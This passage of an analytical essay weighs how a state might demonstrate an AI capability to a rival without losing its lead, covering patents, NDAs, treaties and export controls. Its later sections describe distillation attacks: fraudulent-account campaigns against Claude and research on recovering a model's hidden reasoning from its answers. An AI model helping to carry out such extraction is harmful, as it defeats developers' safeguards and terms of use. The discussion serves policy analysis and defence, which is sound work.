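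Mowshowitz also records a smaller slip involving separate research by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum systems. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the work, posted a hash commitment to a paper's title. A hash commitment is a short published fingerprint that fixes a text and lets others check it later. By the next morning someone had recovered the title. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, so anyone could try likely titles until one produced the same fingerprint.

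Anthropic released the main lattice papers in full later that day, saying that they had no practical consequences for current security. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, was similarly open. It describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic thus published its methods when others could do little harm with them, and otherwise disclosed little more than that its findings existed.

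*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She supported care in disclosing them but opposed slowing the research. Her article appeared the day before the joint statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in defence of their own work. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

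If she is right, secrecy only delays a rival, and the length of the delay depends on why the discovery was possible. If Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses mainly because they had stronger models than anyone else, a rival that obtains a comparable model could find the same weaknesses, so their lead in the discovery would not last much longer than their lead in models.

### How long the lead is

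Estimates of the lead in models range from about two to ten months, depending on the measure. Most estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which users can access only through the developers.

Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An Anthropic model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

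Averages over a longer period are somewhat higher. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The lead also varies by capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests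 are probably the better guide. By these measures, State A's nine-month lead would be long for general ability but plausible for a particular skill.

None of these figures measures A's lead exactly. Laboratories in B may have better models that they have not released, which would make the true lead shorter. It could also be longer, because these comparisons count from a closed model's public release and, as Raschka notes, its developer may have reached the same score earlier in private. The measured lag also reflects the help the followers got from everything the leaders announced, published or sold access to. Without that leakage, the followers would presumably have taken longer.

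### Why an older capability is cheaper to reveal

A can lose at most its remaining lead by making a disclosure. If B would need nine months to match A's model by itself, even receiving the weights would save B at most nine months. As B makes progress, A's lead shrinks, and so does the most A can lose.

The table applies this to the invented case, in which B needs one month to commit itself, five to find a method and three for the training run. All the figures are invented, and B is assumed to believe what A discloses and to test one method at a time. Each figure in the table includes what B gains from knowing the model exists.

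| What A discloses | Months of lead lost if disclosed today | Months lost if disclosed six months later |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | 1 | 0 |
| Its existence and a detail that rules out two methods | 3 | 0 |
| Test scores | 1.5 | 0 |
| Samples of its research | 2 | 0.5 |
| Free querying | 3 | 1 |
| The method | 6 | 0 |
| The weights | Almost 9 | Almost 3 |

Of the things A could disclose, the method loses the most value to B over time. Today it would spare B all its experiments, but in six months B will have finished them and have only the training run ahead. Querying keeps some of its value because B could still use the answers to improve the model it is training. If A's lead were shorter, the method would help B little even today. If A were only four months ahead, close to Epoch AI's average, and B's training run took three months, the method could save B only one month.

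Waiting reduces what A gives away only if B is already working towards the same goal. If B has not thought of a capability, revealing it later gives away as much as revealing it now, because B starts catching up only when it hears of it. The limit also applies to each capability separately. If A used the same method to build a newer model, explaining how it trained the old one would also reduce its lead in the new one.

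A disclosure that gives away less also proves less. If A waits until B is three months from matching the model and then lets B test it, B learns only that A is at least three months ahead. A would prove more if it could show when it first had the model, perhaps with a hash commitment published at the time. B could then compare that date with its own progress and see that it had once been nine months behind, though it would still have to judge whether A had kept advancing as quickly since.

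## Patents, trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements between rival states

State A can wait or choose its evidence carefully to reduce what State B learns from a disclosure, but B can still use whatever it learns. Arrow made an exception to his paradox for sellers who keep property rights in the use of information. Patents, trade secret law and nondisclosure agreements give inventors such rights, or something close to them, but only if a court will enforce them, and A and B have no court in common.

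### How the law protects a seller at home

To get a patent, an inventor must publicly describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. In return, the inventor can stop anyone else in the country that granted the patent from making, using or selling the invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. This applies even to people who later invent the same thing independently, so the patent owner has to prove that they are using the invention, but not where they got it.

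Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken care to keep secret. It punishes people who obtain the information improperly, for example by theft, bribery or breach of confidence. Anyone who discovers the same thing independently, or works it out by taking apart a product they bought, may use it. A company that explains its method to a stranger who has not promised to keep it secret may lose the protection.

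A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) deals with that last danger. Before hearing the information, the listener promises to keep it to himself and to use it only for an agreed purpose, such as deciding whether to buy. If he breaks the promise, the seller can sue him.

Patents would suit A badly even if B's courts were fair. A would have to publish its training method, and B could then use it inside a guarded data centre where A could not see it. Trade secrets and NDAs let A avoid publishing the method, but A would have to prove that B copied it.

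### Patents and the timing of licences

Gans, Hsu and Stern (2007), in *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market for Ideas*, tested whether patents help start-ups sell their technology by looking at when the start-ups signed licences. Without obstacles to a deal, a start-up and its customer would sign early, because delay would lose them sales and they could adjust the price for doubts about the patent. A surge in licensing just after the patent office decides would suggest that something had been delaying deals.

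Gans and colleagues studied 198 pairs of patents and licences, from deals announced between 1990 and 1999. They examined how licensing changed after the notice of allowance, in which the US patent office tells an applicant which claims it will grant. The notice came more than 32 months after the application on average, and 73% of the licences followed it. After adjusting for industry, year of application and length of the wait, they estimated that the notice raised the rate of licensing by 70–80%. If 2% of the unlicensed technologies would have been licensed in a given month without the notice, about 3.5% would have been licensed with it. The formal grant, some six months later, had no further effect.

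The effect was smaller where start-ups had other protection, such as copyright, and in places like Silicon Valley, where brokers and reputations may provide some of the same protection. The delay before the notice is consistent with fear of expropriation, but could also come from the time needed to find a partner. The sample includes only technologies that were eventually licensed, so it cannot show how many deals never happened. Even so, about a quarter of the start-ups signed before they knew what rights they would get, so a settled patent is not essential to a deal.

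A 1999 American law required the patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing, instead of when it granted the patent. Inventors therefore had to reveal their ideas while their rights were still uncertain, which allowed economists to study the effect of publication separately from that of the patent itself. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that the law shortened the delay before licensing in the biomedical industry by about 10 months on average. Licences became more common before the grant, especially soon after publication. If fear of copying were the main obstacle to sales, earlier publication should have hurt them instead. Customers could now find and read about the inventions sooner, and inventors could still expect a patent to follow.

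In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not affect. After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner, a sign that knowledge was spreading faster. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer companies were duplicating each other's research. Less duplication benefits a single economy, but it would hurt A, because the work that B no longer needed to duplicate would be part of A's lead.

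### Confidentiality agreements in an online market

NDAs are hard to study because companies rarely reveal them. In *Great Ideas (Don't) Sell Themselves*, an MIT thesis, Gius (2023) observed them in an online marketplace for young digital businesses built on ideas that their owners cannot patent. Sellers can require buyers to sign an NDA before seeing the details, and can have the marketplace verify the business's advertising revenue. Gius found that better sellers used both tools, but the NDAs drove many buyers away and worked less well than verification.

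A companion paper, *Do NDAs Help to Sell Ideas?*, examined 900 of the agreements. Sellers who required them were 24% more likely to share their profit and loss statements. But they received 29% fewer bids, and their businesses were 6% less likely to sell.

Gius, Kapacinskaite and Mare (2026), in *Markets for Acquisitions on Digital Platforms*, studied 246,661 businesses listed on the online marketplace Flippa between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the listings required an NDA, but these were for much larger businesses, with average reported revenue of about $40,200 a month, against $2,800 for the others. Only 29.4% of the NDA listings sold, compared with 51.4% of the rest. Much of that gap arose because larger and older businesses are harder to sell. After adjusting for size, age, type of business and date, the difference was 7.7 percentage points, mostly because sellers who required NDAs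 preferred fixed prices to auctions.

In October 2021 Flippa introduced standard NDA templates, and a few months later it let buyers who had proved they could pay sign without waiting for the seller's approval. The share of listings with an NDA rose from about 1% to 5%. Among the businesses most likely to need secrecy, it rose from 17% to 28%, and more such businesses joined the site. So some owners had been staying away, or listing without protection, because NDAs were too much trouble. After the change, the platform completed fewer sales but at higher prices.

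Even sellers with an NDA disclosed selectively. In fixed-price listings, they were more likely than other sellers to attach profit and loss statements, but no more likely to attach customer lists. Gius and colleagues infer that they held back the most easily exploited material until later private negotiations.

Verification gave buyers a reliable result without telling them how the seller had achieved it. According to *Measuring Welfare Losses in Markets for Ideas*, also based on these marketplace data, businesses with verified revenue were only 6.3% more likely to sell but fetched prices 2.7 times higher. A simulation suggested that removing verification from everyone would destroy 47% of the gains from trade. The thesis had estimated a 63% loss, with only 17% fewer sales. Both estimates imply that the paradox does most of its harm to the few best ideas, which suggests that it would be a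 serious problem for a state trying to prove an exceptional capability.

### Why sellers hold back even under an agreement

Anton and Yao's earlier models left out property rights in ideas, but their *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* (2008) gives the seller a right to sue for unauthorised use. The seller, whose know-how is either more or less valuable, first decides whether to keep or waive that right. Two buyers see his choice and decide whether to take part. He then reveals some of his know-how, and the buyers bid for the rest.

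The right to sue imposes an expected penalty, K, on a buyer that looked at the idea, lost the bidding and still succeeded in the market later. A buyer that never looked pays nothing. K includes the chance that a court will wrongly blame a buyer that used only its own research.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the product is worth 100 to a company that succeeds alone. The winning buyer has an 80% chance of success. The losing buyer has a 20% chance with its own knowledge and a 50% chance if it uses what the seller disclosed. The losing buyer therefore succeeds alone with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is honest and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 if it copies. If K is 30, it keeps 70 when it succeeds alone, whether or not it copied, so its expected return is 2.8 if it is honest and 7 if it copies. Copying is more profitable at any K below 100. Above 100, success is unprofitable, so the buyer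 gives up its own research as well as copying.

When K, the penalty for breaking the nondisclosure agreement, is high enough, the seller can safely reveal everything. Anton and Yao think penalties this high are unusual in practice because courts are unwilling to impose them. When K is lower, the seller expects some copying and limits what he reveals, even with an agreement in place.

The risk of a false accusation also explains why buyers avoid NDAs. In a survey that Anton and Yao cite, nearly half of 243 corporations would not look at an unsolicited idea unless the inventor first waived confidentiality. In their model, a seller with valuable know-how may waive confidentiality to attract such buyers. Sellers with less valuable know-how then do the same to avoid looking weak, so the first seller has to reveal more to stand out.

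State B would face a similar choice if A asked it to sign an agreement with real penalties. B's laboratories are working on similar models, so once B had seen A's evidence, any success of theirs would expose it to an accusation of copying. A penalty large enough to stop B from copying might amount to a ban on matching A at all, and B would do better to refuse to see the evidence. If the penalties were trivial, B would sign readily because it could break the agreement without serious consequences.

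### Proving where an idea came from

Anton and Yao observe that a court enforcing an NDA must find out who knew what and when, and whether the listener used what he heard. This is especially hard if the listener might have had the idea anyway.

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that B will copy A's method after seeing it. Copying would certainly give B a working method within six months, while B's own research would have a 40% chance of producing one by then. If B has the method working six months later, the probability that it copied is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%, which is hardly enough to justify a serious penalty. If B's own research had only a 5% chance of success, the probability would be 95%. An accusation is therefore more convincing the further behind the rival was.

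A dispute over an enzyme in the autumn of 2026 shows that such a question can stay open even when everyone involved can speak freely. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced on 23 September that its model Claude had discovered the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a set of repeated DNA sequences in bacteria that became the basis of gene editing. About 950 copies of Claude had searched a large database of genetic sequences for 21 hours.

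Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had published nothing about them, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reported his account. He told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used the information to train later models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

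Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also acknowledged that previous studies had identified the system's central enzyme.

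Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. It traces this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence supports independent discovery, but the transcripts do not record what the model learned in training, and outsiders have only the company's word for that. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, told the Times that many researchers already knew about these systems. If so, Claude could more easily have found them without help from Copenhagen.

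Better records would have answered only part of the question. The Copenhagen team could prove what it knew in 2022 if it had made a hash commitment then, and Anthropic's logs could show what the team had typed into Claude. Neither would show whether that information affected the search. State A could prepare the same kinds of evidence before meeting B, and B could deposit a sealed record of what its researchers already knew, to clear itself later. But B would have to open its laboratories to A to prove that it had worked independently after the meeting.

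### What treaties offer

The main international agreement on these rights is TRIPS, which has bound members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. Each member must let foreign inventors obtain patents in its territory. Article 39 also requires members to let people and companies stop others from acquiring or using their secrets dishonestly, and a footnote lists breach of contract and breach of confidence as dishonest practices. In principle, a company from State A that showed its model to a company in State B under an NDA could sue for a breach in B's courts.

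The protection is weaker when B's government itself uses the information. Article 31 lets governments use a patented invention without the owner's permission if they pay for it. Under United States law, for example, a patent owner can claim compensation from the federal government but cannot make it stop using the invention. A patent therefore could not stop B's military laboratories from using a method, even if B followed every rule.

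Article 73's security exception allows a member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". A member may also refuse to supply any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests, so B would have a treaty right to withhold the laboratory records that might prove copying.

Members cannot use the exception to excuse every breach. In October 2018 Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect a Qatari sports broadcaster from piracy. A WTO panel agreed in June 2020 that the break in relations between the two countries counted as an emergency. The panel excused measures that had kept the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute the pirates, because it found that this failure had no connection to Saudi security.

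The ruling came 20 months after the complaint, more than twice A's entire lead. It never became binding, because Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when it lost its quorum after the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing state can stall a ruling by appealing it. China, the European Union and some other members agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them. In July 2025 arbitrators under this arrangement ruled partly in the EU's favour in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Even a final WTO ruling normally requires a state only to change its future conduct, so A would get no compensation for a secret it had already lost.

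Governments' conduct suggests that they have little trust in foreign patents to protect sensitive inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order the patent office to withhold a patent and keep the application secret. Several thousand such orders are in force, and the inventor may claim compensation from the government. NATO members agreed in 1960 to protect one another's secret patent applications, which lets an inventor file in an allied country without publishing. They could make this agreement because they already trusted each other with military secrets.

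### Commercial theft and the Chengdu talks

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. They set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime but no tribunal, and the understanding did not cover espionage for national security.

The security company FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the understanding. China was reorganising its armed forces at the time. The United States had also indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, though they never appeared in an American court, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers. If American pressure contributed to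 the decline, the threat of sanctions and exposure probably mattered more than the promise. The effect did not last, at least in the view of the American government, which in December 2018 charged two more Chinese hackers and accused China of breaking its word.

Such an understanding would do little to protect State A. State B would not need to break in, because A would have invited it to look. B could also say, often truthfully, that it wanted the information for its national security.

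The two governments disagree about whether some forms of copying from AI models are theft. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation, in which developers collect the output of American models to train their own, and warned that some of it could be intellectual-property theft. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it did amount to theft, but a US official said they made no concrete commitments. American agencies made the accusation publicly in September.

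China's position has some basis in law, since distillation is not illegal in itself and developers elsewhere use it too. Proof is easier here than in the enzyme dispute, because Chinese researchers have published papers describing how they trained models on American output. But the United States lacks a rule that both governments accept. The same official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one cause among several, including progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

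### Terms of service and regional blocks

AI companies have tried to protect their models with contracts. OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission. As with an NDA, the customer accepts these terms before receiving anything. A foreign laboratory that breaks them has little to fear from an American court if it has no assets in the United States, though the AI company can close its account.

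The threat of losing an account deters customers who want to keep their access and cannot easily open another. A state that wants only one demonstration of a model has no account to lose. A could promise B further access if B respected the terms, but B might already have learned what it needed from the first demonstration.

A regional block goes further by refusing customers in certain countries. OpenAI cut off access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned from a country it does not serve, such as China. A block makes copying harder, but it does not help a state persuade its rival, because it shuts the rival out.

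### Export controls as a substitute for property rights

State A can enforce an export control against its own companies in its own courts, because it binds the person who has the information, while a patent or an NDA binds the person who receives it. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

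China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but it exempts technology that developers have already made public. It also doesn't cover access through websites, apps and APIs, so foreign customers could still question a restricted Chinese model and keep the answers.

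Controls like these can stop a company from selling or giving away what its government wants to keep, but they don't affect information that has already reached B. For a deliberate disclosure, their main use is to ensure that A's government, rather than a laboratory looking for publicity or customers, decides what to show.

Controls on computer chips work differently, by limiting what B can do with the information it gets. In the invented case, B needs one month to commit itself, five for experiments and three for the final training run. Suppose a shortage of chips makes the experiments and the training run take 50% longer. B then needs 13 months instead of nine. If A reveals its method, B saves 8.5 months instead of six, because the experiments it skips would have been slower and more expensive. But the training run still takes B 4.5 months instead of three. Chip controls therefore make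 each disclosure more valuable to B, but also leave A further ahead afterward.

A could also use export controls on chips as a penalty, by telling B that it will tighten the supply if B misuses what it sees. This threat would have more force than any of the treaties, because A could carry it out without a court. The threat is weaker if A is going to tighten the supply anyway, because a rival that expects new restrictions every few months, whatever it does, has little reason to give up copying to avoid them. On 16 November 2026, two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

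A would therefore have to hold some restrictions in reserve and say exactly what would trigger them. The best triggers would be acts that A can observe itself, such as taking recordings out of a demonstration or sending a model far more questions than the two sides agreed. A could confirm these within hours from its guards' reports and server logs. "Using our ideas" would be a poor trigger, since A could rarely prove it against a close competitor. B's researchers would still leave with whatever they could remember, and A would have to accept getting nothing in return for that part of the disclosure.

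## Letting a rival query the model: copying by distillation

Letting State B put its own questions to the model through an API would persuade B better than showing it samples that State A had picked. But B could keep the answers and use them to train its own model, a process called distillation, and no contract or treaty would reliably stop it. How much A lost would depend on how many answers B collected, how much reasoning they contained, and what B could already do.

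### How distillation works

A laboratory that wants to copy a skill first needs prompts, the questions and tasks it will send to the teacher. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding them is often the hardest part today. The laboratory then collects the teacher's answers and discards the poor ones. In mathematics and coding, a program can often identify the poor ones by comparing each answer with a known solution or running the code.

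The next step is supervised training, in which the student receives a prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training program then changes the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's actual tokens more likely. After thousands of examples, the student answers new questions more like the teacher would.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The student attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The student must learn from its own attempts at this stage, but earlier training on the teacher's answers can make the first successes much more common. Suppose a student solves one type of problem once in 10,000 attempts (the figures are invented). In 64 attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once, so training will usually have no success to reinforce.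 If the teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in 100, the chance of at least one success rises to 47%.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on small models that solve mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone usually produced better models than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced the best ones.

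### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

A reasoning model's working often runs to thousands of words. The final answer alone shows a student model what to answer but not how to get there. Training on the working also teaches it the steps, including how to divide up a problem and when to check a result, and it can reuse those methods on other problems.

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured the difference with DeepSeek's R1, which shows its reasoning. They collected its responses to 10,000 questions and used them to train two much smaller student models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of problems each student answered correctly on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry.

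| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries of the reasoning | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Answers and full reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on bare answers made Qwen worse and hardly helped Llama. Training on full reasoning improved both, but Qwen gained little on MATH500, perhaps because Alibaba had already tuned it for that kind of test. On a coding test, though, full reasoning lowered Llama's score from 13.1% to 9.8%, while raising Qwen's from 28.9% to 33.2%.

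### What the copier must already have

After training on the same reasoning examples, Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench and Llama only 23.8%, so a copier's results depend heavily on the model it starts with. R1 scored 87.1%. A few thousand examples can teach a student model how to approach a problem, but not the broad knowledge that a large model gets from its original training.

The copier also needs computing power to train that base model and then run reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which Lambert wrote in reply to Anthropic, points out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student's own attempts. But distillation saves some computing because the teacher's owner produces the examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive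 query, according to AsiaOne.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled in secret do not match the full performance of the original, though they can appear to on selected tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic 2026) replied that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Distillation is only one stage of a student model's training, so the student can still overtake its teacher later. State B could therefore use answers from State A's model to get started on a skill, then improve on them with its own computers.

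### What American companies and agencies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most concerned coding, software tool use and reasoning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

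In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported an alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) again reported higher numbers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It also accused Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and reported that SenseTime had bought transcripts from resellers that recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

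These counts overstate the amount of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it also needed them to serve its customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

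*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, added up the February and June disclosures and found a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP described these figures as a provider's allegations, which nobody had independently verified. It also compared the best American and Chinese models on an index from Epoch AI, where the gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. SCSP warned that such figures cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

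The US government made a stronger claim in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

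Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists the American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out between July and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the advisory describes R1 as a model from early 2025. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted earlier accusations about R1.

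In November, AsiaOne carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In these records, Chinese researchers and companies themselves describe training on the output of American models. Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller models. The government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but contained no instruction to distil American models. The review is good evidence that the practice is common, but it does not show how much of China's progress depends on it.

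Both accusers have something to gain. Anthropic competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export restrictions it already supported. The three agencies work for a government that imposes them. AI companies and governments also object to distillation for reasons that have little to do with a commercial lead. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says that the Chinese armed forces and police use models partly distilled from Western ones.

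### How much distillation matters

In February, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' progress. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, but he took the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimated that they yielded 150–400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the supervised training data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. That much data could noticeably improve a model, but only after more research, because training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes another model worse.

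Lambert based his judgement about DeepSeek on a number that Anthropic has since raised about eightyfold. In his later article, he argued that distillation was becoming less important because laboratories now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. That argument does not depend on the number. He also doubted that Anthropic's Fable 5 had any effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the two appeared too close together, but according to the government's advisory, Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic described the campaigns it had traced as attacks on its Opus models, and mentioned only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

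Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks that cutting off Chinese laboratories would not slow them much. In his view, distilled examples mainly give a model a start before reinforcement learning produces the large gains. Developers can even skip these examples, as DeepSeek did with one version of R1, though its training was less efficient. Chinese companies could also pay their own experts to write out solutions, as American laboratories do, but they copy from models because it is cheaper. The people who were familiar with Chinese developers and disputed Washington's account of distillation took a similar view.

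Lambert and Millidge have their own stake in the question, since both have trained models on other models' output. But their account of how reinforcement learning limits the role of distillation agrees with the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, whereas Washington's account rests largely on the volume of copying. The evidence better supports the more modest view that distillation saves a competent laboratory time and money, and that a laboratory with a strong base model and enough computers could do without it.

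State A would still have reason to worry, because Lambert expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind and has no training examples of its own, such as research-level physics. A would be demonstrating a skill of this kind, since there would be little point in showing B something that B's models could already do.

### How many answers would help a rival

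The Reuters review included a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published two months after o1 first appeared. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen with 72 billion weights. If B kept a few thousand full answers from a demonstration, it would therefore have as much material as this group chose to use.

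Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit at about the same scale. They queried GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that shows only summaries of its reasoning, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning they had approximately recovered from its replies. Qwen's score on JEEBench rose from 28.3% to 38.8% with 5,000 queries, 43.7% with 10,000 (which cost $173) and 44.5% with 15,000. On MATH500, the first 5,000 queries lowered its score from 71.2% to 67.0%, but 15,000 raised it to 80.8%.

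Much of this benefit was available without GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen also reached 43.7% on JEEBench when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on R1's reasoning, which anyone can obtain. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so GPT-5.4 mini's replies could add little. When the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker open model, Qwen scored 19.7% without GPT-5.4 mini's replies and 31.6% with them. The danger to A depends on how far its model surpasses the teachers B already has. If A really is nine months ahead, its situation is closer to the case with the weaker open model.

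Anthropic uses a similar threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's risk assessment, the company counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and gets a real improvement in coding, cyberattack or biology skills. Google reported a larger attack on its Gemini models, involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a website on law and security.

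| Number of answers or exchanges | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 | o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected |
| 5,000–15,000 | Queries in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues |
| About 10,000 | Volume at which Anthropic may count an attack as successful |
| 100,000 | Attack on Gemini that Google reported |
| 150,000 | DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic counted them in February 2026 |
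| About 1 million | Prompts in a typical supervised training set, according to Lambert |
| 28.8 million | Alibaba's exchanges from 22 April to 5 June 2026, according to Anthropic |
| 151 million | Alibaba's exchanges from May to July 2026, according to Anthropic |

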